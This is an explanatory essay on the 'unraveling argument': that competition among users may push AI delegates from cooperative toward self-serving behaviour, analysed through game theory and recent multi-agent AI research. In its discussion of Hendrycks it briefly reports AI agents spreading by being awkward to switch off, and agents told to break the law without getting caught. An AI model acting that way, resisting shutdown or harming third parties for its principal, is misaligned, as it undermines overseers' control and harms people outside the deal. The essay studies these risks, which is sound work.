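# The unraveling argument: why competition might drive out cooperative AI delegates

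## The argument and the terms it uses

The unraveling argument is a prediction about the market for AI agents, which people and firms increasingly use to bargain, bid, apply for things and share resources on their behalf. These agents can differ in how hard they push their user's advantage at other people's expense. According to the argument, each user gains by picking an agent that pushes hard, whatever the other users pick, so the more considerate agents lose the market. Yet every user would be better off if they had all kept considerate ones. The reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it does not assume that any agent malfunctions or disobeys.

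*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with most of the elements of the argument. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, draw on one online service that limits the rate of requests. An assistant can hold back to keep the service available, or it can grab capacity for its user. If too many grab capacity, the service throttles requests and everyone waits longer. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no channel for agreeing on fair use. Requests go out too fast for a user to approve each one, so the user instead decides the policy, the general instruction that the assistant follows. Something similar has already happened by accident, when crawlers gathering text to train large language models (LLMs) overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some of them down.

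Suppose, using invented figures, that a hundred assistants share the service. An assistant that switches from holding back to grabbing gains 1 unit of benefit for its user and causes 2 units of delay, spread evenly across all hundred users. Its own user bears 0.02 units of that delay, for a net gain of 0.98. The gain from switching is the same however many others grab. But if all hundred switch, each user gains 1 unit and loses 2, ending up 1 unit worse off than if every assistant had held back.

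### The five steps

A principal is the person or organisation an AI agent acts for. A delegate is an AI agent that makes choices for a principal in dealings with others. A self-serving delegate pursues its principal's gain even when others lose more than the principal gains. A cooperative delegate gives up some gain for its principal when taking it would cause others a larger loss.

1. A self-serving delegate earns its principal more than a cooperative one would, whatever delegates the other principals choose.
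2. Principals can see this, or infer it from results, and they can switch.
3. Providers supply the delegates that principals demand.
4. The share of cooperative delegates therefore falls towards zero.
5. Every principal ends up worse off than if nobody had switched.

The fall in the cooperative share follows from the three claims above, apart from some friction. The claim that everyone ends up worse off needs more support. If all principals are alike, and every switch takes more from the others than it gains for the one who switches, then the total shrinks with each switch, and equal shares of a smaller total leave everyone worse off. If principals differ, some can gain even as the total shrinks. For example, a user who rarely needs the throttled service may lose little from the congestion and still benefit from grabbing.

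The phrase "every principal" also leaves out bystanders. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people generally want firms to compete on price, and that cooperation between pricing algorithms is collusion. If sellers' delegates stop cooperating with each other, the sellers lose and their customers gain. The argument is a reason for worry only where the lost restraint did more good than harm overall.

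### Two games

A choice is dominant when it gives a player a better result than the alternative, whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game in which dominant choices lead to an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperating. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

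An assurance game has almost the same payoffs. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) gives payoffs of this form for conditional cooperators, people who cooperate when they expect enough others to do so. They get an additional benefit from mutual cooperation, large enough that they prefer it to exploiting a cooperative partner. If that benefit is 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same.

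| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, other defects | Assurance game, other cooperates | Assurance game, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, a player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the payoffs are 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Trust does not change this, because even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate earns more by defecting.

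In the assurance game, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 5*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a group that already cooperates can keep doing so. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make it resemble an assurance game. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the textbook case, in which the game has no fixed end and players can sustain cooperation if they value the future enough and respond to any defection by defecting from then on.

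The argument starts from the claim that a person does better with a self-serving delegate whatever delegates others choose, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If the choice is an assurance game instead, cooperative delegates would disappear only if something first pushed their share, or people's expectation of it, below the threshold above which a cooperative delegate is the better choice.

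### Loyal delegates, bad results

A "self-serving" delegate is one that serves its principal rather than itself. The assistant that grabs capacity does what its user would want, at least if the user considers only response time. The unraveling argument therefore differs from the more familiar worry that an AI system will pursue goals its owner never gave it.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) define the difference between control problems and cooperation problems precisely in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their model, only the delegates act, and each outcome has one set of payoffs for the delegates and another for the principals. A control problem arises when a delegate fails to act in line with its own principal's preferences. A cooperation problem arises among the delegates, and it can arise even when each of them acts just as its principal would wish.

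Their example is a pair of self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. If a passenger prefers the scenic road and the car takes the motorway anyway, control has failed. For the cars themselves the motorway is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but if both pick the same road, congestion takes 3 off the motorway or 2 off the beachfront. Suppose the passengers' preferences match. The motorway is then dominant, worth 3 against 2 when the other car is on it and 6 against 0 when it is not. Both cars take it and get 3 each, a total of 6, when splitting up would have yielded 6 and 2, a total of 8. A cooperative delegate would give up 1 by moving to the beachfront so that the other could gain 3. (If both gave way at once they would meet on the beachfront and get nothing, so restraint takes some coordination too.)

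Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game with two players and two actions can have a single equilibrium that loses almost all the welfare at stake, even when both delegates are perfectly loyal and competent, meaning that each shares its principal's preferences and responds perfectly to the other. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each side 0.99, mutual defection gives each side 0.01, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other side gets 0. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 0.01 whatever the other player does. Both sides therefore defect, and each gets 0.98 less than it would have if both had cooperated.

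The same authors split both control and cooperation into alignment (are the preferences similar?) and capability (how well do the players act on them?). They show that one can fix any three of these four measures and still find a game in which the fourth takes any given value. Making delegates more loyal to their principals, or better at serving them, therefore does not by itself make the delegates better at getting along with each other. In simulations of small random games, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures.

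Sourbut and colleagues, however, take the delegates as given and do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate. The unraveling argument is about that response. It adds a market, in which a cooperation problem that considerate delegates had solved could return because principals replace those delegates one by one.

### What "unraveling" means

Unraveling is a process in which each departure from cooperation makes, or leaves, the next departure worthwhile, until little or no cooperation remains. In the shared service example, each switch only leaves the next one worthwhile, because the gain of 0.98 is there from the start. The Traveler's Dilemma, a game Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss, has the stronger form, in which each departure makes the next one worthwhile. Two agents jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only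 as good as the lower choice. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If they tie, they split the bonus.

If both agents start at 7, each earns 9. One agent can earn 10 by dropping to 6. The best reply to a partner at 6 is 5, although 5 is not the best reply to a partner at 7. The undercutting therefore continues down to 0, where each earns 2. Both agents at 0 is the only equilibrium, even though both care mostly about quality. In partial unraveling, the process would stop earlier, with some cooperative delegates still in use.

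Economists already use the word "unraveling" for at least four other things. In a lemons market, buyers cannot tell good items from bad, so they offer an average price; the owners of the best items withdraw, the average falls, and the process repeats. In early contracting, employers make offers earlier each year to get ahead of their rivals. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) traces this and other timing problems through several dozen markets. In a game with a known last round, backward induction removes cooperation from that round, then from the one before it, and so on back to the first. In voluntary disclosure, the sellers with the best products reveal their quality, which makes silence a bad sign about the remaining sellers, until nearly everyone reveals what they know.

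Even within insurance, "unraveling" has two meanings. *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (Hendren, 2014) distinguishes markets with no gains from trade, a sense that goes back to the economist George Akerlof, from markets where the standard notion of competitive equilibrium fails to describe what insurers do. In Hendren's model, the two cannot occur together. The delegate argument most resembles early contracting, where participants understand what is happening and still gain by moving first. It can also take the lemons form if principals' counterparts cannot tell which kind of delegate they face.

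### Who has made the argument, and what it depends on

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives an early version of the argument, in which less constrained agents have more options and therefore outcompete more constrained ones. His "selfish" agents act against human interests in general, so his conclusion goes well beyond delegates loyal to somebody.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) come closest to stating the market version in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They start from an old point about bargaining, that a principal often does better by sending someone who is less desperate to reach agreement. There are practical limits on how far a principal can choose a human negotiator's preferences, and those limits are looser for AI agents. They sketch a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They call a race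 to the bottom that destroys the surplus "a dangerous possibility", but they offer it as a problem for economists to work on and do not derive it.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the more everyday example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. They stress that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge, and that users and developers exert selection pressure whenever they discard one system for another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a wide-ranging survey, describes pressure on the principals themselves, with the more conscientious actors lowering their standards to keep up. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the obvious remedy, rules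 requiring AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, may make exploitation of those systems routine.

Most of the argument is reasoning about incentives, with little evidence from actual markets for delegates. Willis and colleagues did simulate users who copy set-ups that earn more, and found that selfish instructions came to dominate in groups of 64, though less reliably in groups of four. Ao and Wu dispute that constraint is inherently a handicap, because a constraint that others can see changes how they respond.

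That objection bears on the claim that self-serving delegates benefit their principals whatever delegates others choose. The claim is most secure when counterparts cannot observe the choice and the principal bears little of the resulting harm. Switching depends on whether principals can tell which delegates earn more and whether changing delegates is easy. Supply depends on what providers are willing and permitted to sell. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic already fix some limits that users cannot override and leave other behaviour adjustable. It remains an open choice whether ordinary restraint, such as not booking every table in town, belongs among the fixed limits.

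The unraveling argument is therefore a set of conditional claims that have to be tested one at a time. Proof that self-serving delegates earn more would not establish that principals will switch to them, and even if everyone switched, some principals or their customers might be better off.

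## When a self-serving delegate pays whatever others choose

Suppose that *n* principals all use cooperative delegates, and one switches to a self-serving delegate. The switch gives that principal a gain of *g* but does total harm *h*, which falls equally on all *n* principals, including the switcher. The switcher therefore bears *h*/*n* of the harm and gains *g* − *h*/*n* overall.

If *s* of the other principals have already switched, a principal who keeps a cooperative delegate gets −*sh*/*n*, and one who switches gets *g* − (*s* + 1)*h*/*n*. The difference is still *g* − *h*/*n*, because the principal bears the harm from the other *s* delegates either way. A self-serving delegate is thus the dominant choice if *g* exceeds *h*/*n*. Each switch changes the group's total payoff by *g* − *h*, so switching harms the group if *h* exceeds *g*. When *g* lies between *h*/*n* and *h*, the choice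 is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Take *n* = 10, *g* = 2 and *h* = 10. Each self-serving delegate then costs every principal 1.

| Other principals with self-serving delegates | Payoff with a cooperative delegate | Payoff with a self-serving delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −8 |

The first principal to switch to a self-serving delegate gains 1, and the other nine lose 1 each. A second switch cancels the first switcher's gain, and a third leaves that principal worse off than at the start. But that principal would lose another 1 by returning to a cooperative delegate, however many others have switched. Once all ten have switched, each is at −8 instead of 0.

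According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), players need to know only their own payoffs to apply the dominance argument. A principal in the example does not have to guess what the other nine will do or know what they want. The argument does assume that each switch has the same effects however many came before it, and that nobody reacts to it. A principal who ran several of the ten delegates would bear more of the harm from each switch, and rivals who could see the switch might respond.

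The public goods game, often used in experimental economics, has the same structure. Each of *n* players either keeps an endowment *E* or contributes it. The experimenter multiplies the total contributed by *r* and divides the result equally among all the players. A player who keeps the endowment gains *E* and deprives the group of *rE*, so *E* corresponds to *g* and *rE* to *h*. Keeping is dominant if *r* is below *n*, and everyone would do better if all contributed if *r* is above 1. The temptation to keep is constant here only because each contribution adds as much as the last. The Stanford entry reports Brennan and Brooks's objection that further contributions usually add less and less, so the temptation grows as more people contribute. On a lightly used online service, for instance, one more assistant grabbing capacity might delay hardly anyone.

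Ordinary engineering decisions can produce the same pattern. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of an agent as a game among the people who deploy agents, with payoffs that depend on how the agents later deal with each other. In their example, two parties bargain over a contract. The first picks an expensive model or a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to add a market-price tool, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards its owner. The cheap model is the dominant choice for the first party, and the cheap model plus the tool is dominant for the second. Each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used expensive models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

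The loss to one party is only 0.01, and Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the functions behind these numbers, so the example shows that the problem is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. It also shows that a remedy can make one party worse off. If the platform forbids the tool, total welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that would have used it gets 3.85 instead of 3.90.

### The smallest group that gains by holding back

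The economist Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with ice hockey players who went without helmets. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish not to wear one but went without because the others did, and he thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

Schelling studied either-or choices that affect other people. For each option, he drew a curve showing what a person gets from it as the number of others who cooperate rises. For the ten principals, the curves are parallel straight lines. The self-serving line is always 1 higher than the cooperative line, so the self-serving choice is dominant. Both lines rise because everyone prefers others to cooperate. The cooperative line ends at 0, when all the others cooperate, which is higher than the −8 at the start of the self-serving line, when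 none of them do.

He then asked how many people, *k*, it takes for cooperators to gain even if everyone else defects. In the example, each member of a cooperating group gives up 2 and is spared one unit of harm for every principal in the group. Two principals would break even. Three would each get −7 instead of −8, so *k* is 3. The seven outsiders would do better still, at −5, and any member who left the group would gain 1. So the group needs some way to hold its members to the agreement, but it does not need everyone to join.

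After the first three have committed, the remaining seven still face a dilemma. Three of them could form a second group and move from −5 to −4, and three more could then move from −2 to −1. The last principal would get 1 by staying out and 0 by joining. Schelling noticed that a group can therefore be too large. If eight principals commit at the outset, the other two get 0 each whether they both stay out or both join.

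How *k* changes with the size of the population depends on the case, as Schelling shows by contrasting a lighthouse with whaling. If a lighthouse is worth the same to each shipowner however many others use it, a fixed number of owners can share the cost and come out ahead, regardless of how many free riders there are. In whaling, if enough ships hunt without restraint, the others can find that they gain nothing by holding back, however many of them do so. A rate-limited service would resemble whaling if new users immediately took up whatever capacity the considerate assistants left free, because no group of considerate users could then shorten its own waiting time.

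### Tipping points and stable mixtures

The curves can also cross, and then neither kind of delegate is dominant. Suppose delegates meet in pairs, and a principal gets 4 if both delegates are cooperative, 3 if its delegate exploits a cooperative one, 2 if both are self-serving, and 0 if its delegate is exploited. This is an assurance game. If a share *x* of counterparts is cooperative, a cooperative delegate earns 4*x* on average and a self-serving delegate earns 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. The cooperative delegate is therefore the better choice when *x* exceeds two thirds.

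The tipping point is reached when two thirds of delegates are cooperative. At 70 percent, a cooperative delegate earns 2.8 and a self-serving one 2.7, so principals have reason to switch to cooperative delegates. At 60 percent, the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, so principals have reason to switch to self-serving ones. It is stable for all principals to use cooperative delegates, earning 4 each, or for all to use self-serving ones, earning 2 each. The tipping point depends on how much a principal loses by being exploited instead of matching a self-serving counterpart (here 2 − 0 = 2) and how much it gains by cooperating with a cooperative counterpart instead of exploiting it (here 4 − 3 = 1). Dividing the loss by the sum of the loss and the gain gives 2/3. A larger loss from exploitation raises the tipping point, which makes cooperation harder to start and easier to lose.

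A new market falls short of this point if principals have no idea what to expect, because someone who thinks a counterpart equally likely to be either kind expects 2 from a cooperative delegate and 2.5 from a self-serving one. Game theorists call the self-serving outcome "risk-dominant" in such a case. Schelling, however, thought that assurance problems could need much less enforcement than prisoner's dilemmas. If people choose only once, it may be enough for everyone to expect everyone else to make the better choice. If a bad outcome has already taken hold, enough people have to switch together. When between half and two thirds of principals cooperate, the cooperators get more than the 2 they would get if nobody did, although each would earn a little more by switching to a self-serving delegate.

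Cooperation can also break down when only one player has a dominant reason to defect, a case the Stanford entry describes. Suppose the assurance-game payoffs above apply to the first principal, while the second gets 5 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The second will choose a self-serving delegate whatever the first chooses. If the first knows this, it will also choose one, to get 2 instead of 0. They end up with 2 and 1, when cooperation would have given them 4 and 3.

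Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The game is distinctive because the worst result comes when two self-serving delegates meet. Suppose a delegate earns 4 by exploiting a cooperative one, 3 from mutual cooperation, 1 when exploited and 0 when both are self-serving. If a share *x* of counterparts is cooperative, a cooperative delegate earns 1 + 2*x* on average and a self-serving one 4*x*, so the two earn the same when half the counterparts are cooperative. If the share falls to 40 percent, cooperative delegates earn 1.8 and self-serving ones 1.6, so some principals have reason to switch back to cooperative delegates. Unraveling is therefore only partial, but the stable mixture is still wasteful because everyone earns 2 instead of the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

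| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Self-serving against cooperative | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both self-serving | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperative against self-serving | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| When a cooperative delegate pays more | Never | Above two thirds cooperative | Below half cooperative |
| Stable outcome | All self-serving | All cooperative or all self-serving | Half and half |

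The example with ten principals would turn into chicken if each switch did more harm than the one before. The next switcher would no longer gain once the additional harm exceeded 20, because a tenth of that would cancel the gain of 2. Differences between people can also produce a stable mixture. In one of Schelling's diagrams, people benefit to different degrees from others' cooperation. Once a fifth cooperate, more find it worthwhile, until the share reaches 40 percent. Beyond 40 percent, the additional cooperators would do better to stop.

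In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only if the players value the future enough. Let *d* be the weight a principal gives to the next round relative to the present one, or the probability that there is a next round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting now is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Permanent defection by both remains an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The threat also requires delegates to recognise each other or learn of each other's past conduct, and anonymous assistants on a shared service can do neither. Conitzer and Oesterheld also warn of sudden collapse, citing a model by Moon and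 Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed in that model, the group able to sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

### Telling which game is being played

Most cases can be classified by asking whether a self-serving delegate would earn its principal more than a cooperative one would, first if nearly all counterparts were cooperative and then if nearly all were self-serving. If it earns more in both situations, it is probably the dominant choice, and the case is a prisoner's dilemma provided that everyone would prefer universal cooperation. If it earns more only among self-serving delegates, the case is an assurance game. If it earns more only among cooperative delegates, the case is a game of chicken. If it earns more in neither situation, cooperative delegates need no protection.

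It is therefore useful to know what happens at the extremes. By this test, the rate-limited service is a prisoner's dilemma as long as a user's own share of the delay is small. In bargaining, two delegates that both refuse to give way may lose the deal. If a poor deal is better than none, a principal facing a stubborn counterpart does better to send a flexible delegate, and the game is chicken. If firms' delegates exchange delivery forecasts, and accurate forecasts are valuable only when the other side's are accurate too, the game is an assurance game, because honesty is worthwhile only with an honest counterpart.

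Checking only the extremes can mislead when benefits arrive all at once. The Stanford entry gives the example of 25 voters who all support the same proposal, which needs 13 votes. Voting is wasted effort if few others vote and unnecessary if many do, but it decides the matter if exactly 12 others vote. Similarly, a service may work normally up to some load and then fail. If a user loses 20 when the service fails and gives up 1 by showing restraint, restraint is worthwhile only when there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that it prevents the failure. Users who can see the load may find that the chance is that high. Users who cannot see it may reasonably put the chance lower, and grabbing is then the better choice however cooperative they expect the others to be.

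Groups may also fail to reach a cooperative outcome even when one exists. In Willis and colleagues' simulations of groups of four, some cooperation survived in a public goods game and a shared-resource game, but not in a collective-risk game, where a group has to reach a joint target to avoid a loss.

Where the payoffs are unknown, researchers can measure how the payoff curves for cooperators and defectors change with the number of cooperators. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports such a test in two simulated environments. Five agents, all running the language model GPT-6-Luna, received prompts that differed only in whether they assigned the role of cooperator or defector. The experimenters varied the number of cooperators from none to five, rotated the roles across three runs, and scored every agent individually. Both environments met the conditions for a "sequential social dilemma", but that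 category includes games like assurance and chicken as well as the prisoner's dilemma, so meeting them does not show that defection is dominant. That depends on whether the defectors' curve is higher at every point. Three runs with assigned roles are also weak evidence about delegates that real principals would choose.

The comparison in *OpenSocialJax* holds the behaviour of the *other* agents fixed. This matters because ranking delegates by their earnings could make switching look profitable when it is not. In the example with ten principals, self-serving delegates earn 2 more than cooperative ones, but a principal who switches to one gains only 1, because switching adds to the harm that everyone suffers, including the switcher. With four principals and the same *g* and *h*, self-serving delegates would still earn 2 more than cooperative ones, but a principal who switched would lose 0.5.

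Payoffs can also depend on whether a choice is voluntary. Vanity was one reason for going without a helmet, and Schelling observed that wearing one may look cowardly when it is voluntary but not when it is compulsory. Similarly, a manager might feel weak for choosing an accommodating negotiating agent, but not if every firm had to use one. Measuring payoffs only by earnings would leave out this difference.

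### More than two kinds of delegate

Real delegates can be self-serving to different degrees. A principal might set how many requests an assistant sends, or how long it holds out for a better price, so an argument about two kinds of delegate may seem barely relevant.

In the simplest graded case, half as much pushing brings half the gain and does half the harm. Every additional bit of pushing then benefits the principal if the first bit does, so principals still choose the maximum. Now suppose the gains shrink, so that a delegate's four steps of increasing pushiness bring its principal 12, 5, 2 and 0.5. Each step does 10 units of harm, spread over ten principals, so the delegate's own principal bears 1. The delegate does best for its principal by taking the first three steps and skipping the fourth, whatever the others do. But only the first step brings more than the 10 units of harm it causes.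 If everyone stops after one step, each principal gets 12 − 10 = 2. If everyone takes three, each gets 19 − 30 = −11. Grading therefore produces a stopping point, though a very bad one, and the dominance argument carries over to the choice of level.

Intermediate levels can destroy cooperation that an either-or choice would preserve. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents undercut each other step by step from quality 7 down to 0. If 7 and 0 were the only levels, two agents at 7 would get 9 each, and two at 0 would get 2 each. If one chose 0 while the other chose 7, the first would get 4 and the second 0. This is an assurance game, so two agents at 7 would have no reason to switch. With all the levels available, Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff to end up at 0.

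Schelling found that a middle option can also help. In the assurance game, a self-serving delegate earns 2 + *x* and a cooperative one earns 4*x*. A guarded delegate, which does others as much good as a cooperative one but protects itself better, would earn 2.1 + 1.2*x*, where *x* is now the combined share of cooperative and guarded delegates. Guarded delegates earn more than self-serving ones from the start, so principals adopt them and *x* rises. Above 75 percent, the fully cooperative delegate earns the most, and the market can move to the outcome worth 4 each. Schelling admitted that it may be hard to think of real cases with this pattern. Whether such a delegate exists is a question about product design, which the theory does not cover.

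Some choices are either-or no matter how many settings a delegate has. In Schelling's example, a coalition's fixed rules may cover any number of matters, but a person can only join or stay out. Principals would face the same choice with a published standard for considerate agents.

Principals may also be able to refuse to deal. Suppose either side in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can walk away, which leaves both with 2. Walking away from a self-serving delegate is now better than being self-serving in return, so the self-serving choice is no longer dominant. The Stanford entry cites experiments by Orbell and Dawes in which people earned more on average when they had this option. Those who intended to cooperate were also more willing to play, apparently because they expected others to be like themselves and not because they could tell whom to trust. But if each side expects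 the other's delegate to be self-serving, both walk away and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would have got from a deal between cooperative delegates.

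## How single choices move the whole market

A market full of cooperative delegates can stay that way even if every principal would do better with a self-serving one. Dominance describes one principal's options at one moment. Before the market shifts, principals have to learn that self-serving delegates earn more, have somewhere to get one, and be able to switch at a cost smaller than the gain.

### The replicator equation

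Let *x* be the share of principals with cooperative delegates. Now and then a principal meets another at random and compares results. The meeting can change *x* only if the two have different kinds of delegate, and the chance of that is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). If the principal with the lower payoff tends to copy the other, and more so the larger the difference, the share changes at the rate

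d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *S*),

where *C* and *S* are the average payoffs from cooperative and self-serving delegates. Biologists and economists call this the replicator equation.

If self-serving delegates always earn 1 more, *C* − *S* is −1 and the odds of finding a cooperative delegate shrink by a factor of about 2.72 each unit of time. If cooperative delegates start with a 90 percent share, or odds of 9 to 1, the odds fall to 1.22 to 1 at *t* = 2, a share of about 55 percent. At *t* = 4 the share is about 14 percent. How long a unit lasts in practice depends on how often principals compare results and how readily they act on them.

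The share of cooperative delegates falls slowly at first because there are few self-serving delegates to copy. It takes 2.4 units of time to fall from 99 to 90 percent, longer than it takes to fall from 90 to 55 percent. A market could therefore look stable for quite a while after unraveling begins.

The gap can vary with the share. With the assurance-game payoffs used earlier, *C* − *S* equals 3*x* − 2, so the share rises from any point above two thirds and falls from any point below. With the chicken payoffs, the gap is 1 − 2*x*, and the share moves towards one half from either side. The equation gives the same stable outcomes as before and also describes how the share reaches them. Close to a tipping point, the gap is nearly zero, so the share changes very slowly.

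Principals who copy high earners, rather than calculating their own best choice, will switch to self-serving delegates whenever those delegates earn more, even when switching leaves the principals worse off, as in the earlier case with four principals. Imitation can therefore cause unraveling even where self-serving delegates are not the dominant choice.

### Weak feedback, switching costs and loyalty

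Results are often too noisy to show which kind of delegate earns more. Suppose a self-serving delegate earns 1 more per deal on average than a cooperative one, while individual deals vary with a standard deviation of 10. It would take about 800 deals with each kind to tell the gap from chance with reasonable confidence. A household that sells a car every few years will never have enough deals to find out, but a firm with thousands of deals a month can, as can a provider that sees the results of all its users.

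Comparing one's own results before and after a switch can also mislead. A principal who gains 1 by switching, in a month when other people's switches lower everyone's results by 3, sees results drop by 2 and may conclude that the new delegate is worse. If such noise and confusion make principals respond only a tenth as strongly to the gap, the fall from 90 to 55 percent takes 20 units of time instead of 2, but the market still ends up in the same place.

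Switching costs can keep existing users from moving at all. If moving to a new delegate costs 6 and brings 1 a month, it makes sense for someone who will use the delegate for a year but not for someone who needs it for four months. Newcomers don't face these costs. If 5 percent of users leave each month and their replacements all pick self-serving delegates, the cooperative share falls from 90 to 44 percent in 14 months, even if no existing user switches. Lock-in can also wear away, as in Hendrycks's example of Internet Explorer. Microsoft prevented users from removing the browser and some websites required it, yet people left as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites.

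If a fifth of principals are so loyal to cooperative delegates that they would never give them up, the share of cooperative delegates falls towards 20 percent and stops there, which is partial unraveling. Some of this loyalty may be ordinary preference. A principal who values avoiding an inconsiderate agent at 1.5 has no reason to switch for a gain of 1, so the payoffs in the equation have to include whatever people care about when they choose, not only money.

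### Natural selection and products that people choose

Hendrycks argues that the spread of successful agents is literally natural selection. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differences in fitness).

Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because users adapt them to different purposes and give them different limits. For example, one company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught doing so. Traits carry over because developers build new versions from old ones, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. Some agents spread more than others, especially those with looser limits, because they have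 more options. Hendrycks adds that an agent may spread merely by appearing useful, or by being awkward to switch off.

In a more exact version, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a trait must covary with how much an individual passes on and must be part of the reason for that covariance. With two kinds of delegate, the covariance between being cooperative and earning more is *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *S*), the right-hand side of the replicator equation. This covariance alone doesn't meet the causal requirement. If the considerate agents on sale also happen to be the slow ones, they could disappear because they are slow, even if being considerate did them no harm.

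Hendrycks concludes from this that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, including humans. He thinks reciprocity could not prevent this, because humans will eventually have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. But he accepts that AIs might reciprocate with each other, which is the relevant case for delegates. They deal mostly with counterparts that do have something to offer, so his reason for dismissing reciprocity does not apply to the market for delegates, even if it is right about humans and superhuman machines.

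The main objection is that people choose AI products on purpose. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that Lewontin's conditions are so minimal that a process can meet them and still have little in common with evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow features from competitors instead of inheriting them down a single line. They make large, planned changes, where organisms mostly vary in small steps. Above all, they and their customers have some idea of what they want. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, where survival of the fittest need not produce aggression because breeders can select for docility. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that selection works just as well in software as in living things.

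Hendrycks anticipated something like this. He argued that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so calling the process "artificial" selection changes little. In his view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

The domestication argument seems strong against the idea that AI products will turn on their owners, but much weaker against the unraveling argument. Breeders of guard dogs wanted, and got, animals that were gentle with the household and hostile to strangers. A principal who picks a delegate for how well it serves the principal is domesticating it in the same way, and has no reason to care how it treats others unless they can respond. Intelligent choice may even speed up the unraveling, since a principal can foresee the gain from a pushier delegate without trial and error, and a developer can copy the feature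 immediately.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. A market for delegates has features of both, because people make every choice but no one sets the criteria for the market as a whole.

### Simulated users who copy what pays

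In 2026, Willis and colleagues simulated how strategies written by language models spread through imitation. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all at low reasoning effort to save money. For each program, a model received either a Collective instruction, with a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a Selfish one, with a word such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". The model described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, 9,216 in all. A program could not change during play, but it could react to how many others had cooperated.

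Each game lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group splits the result equally. In the collective risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half the group contributes 1 each; if fewer do, the contributions are wasted. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows fully if everyone holds back. A single round of all-out harvesting destroys the stock permanently.

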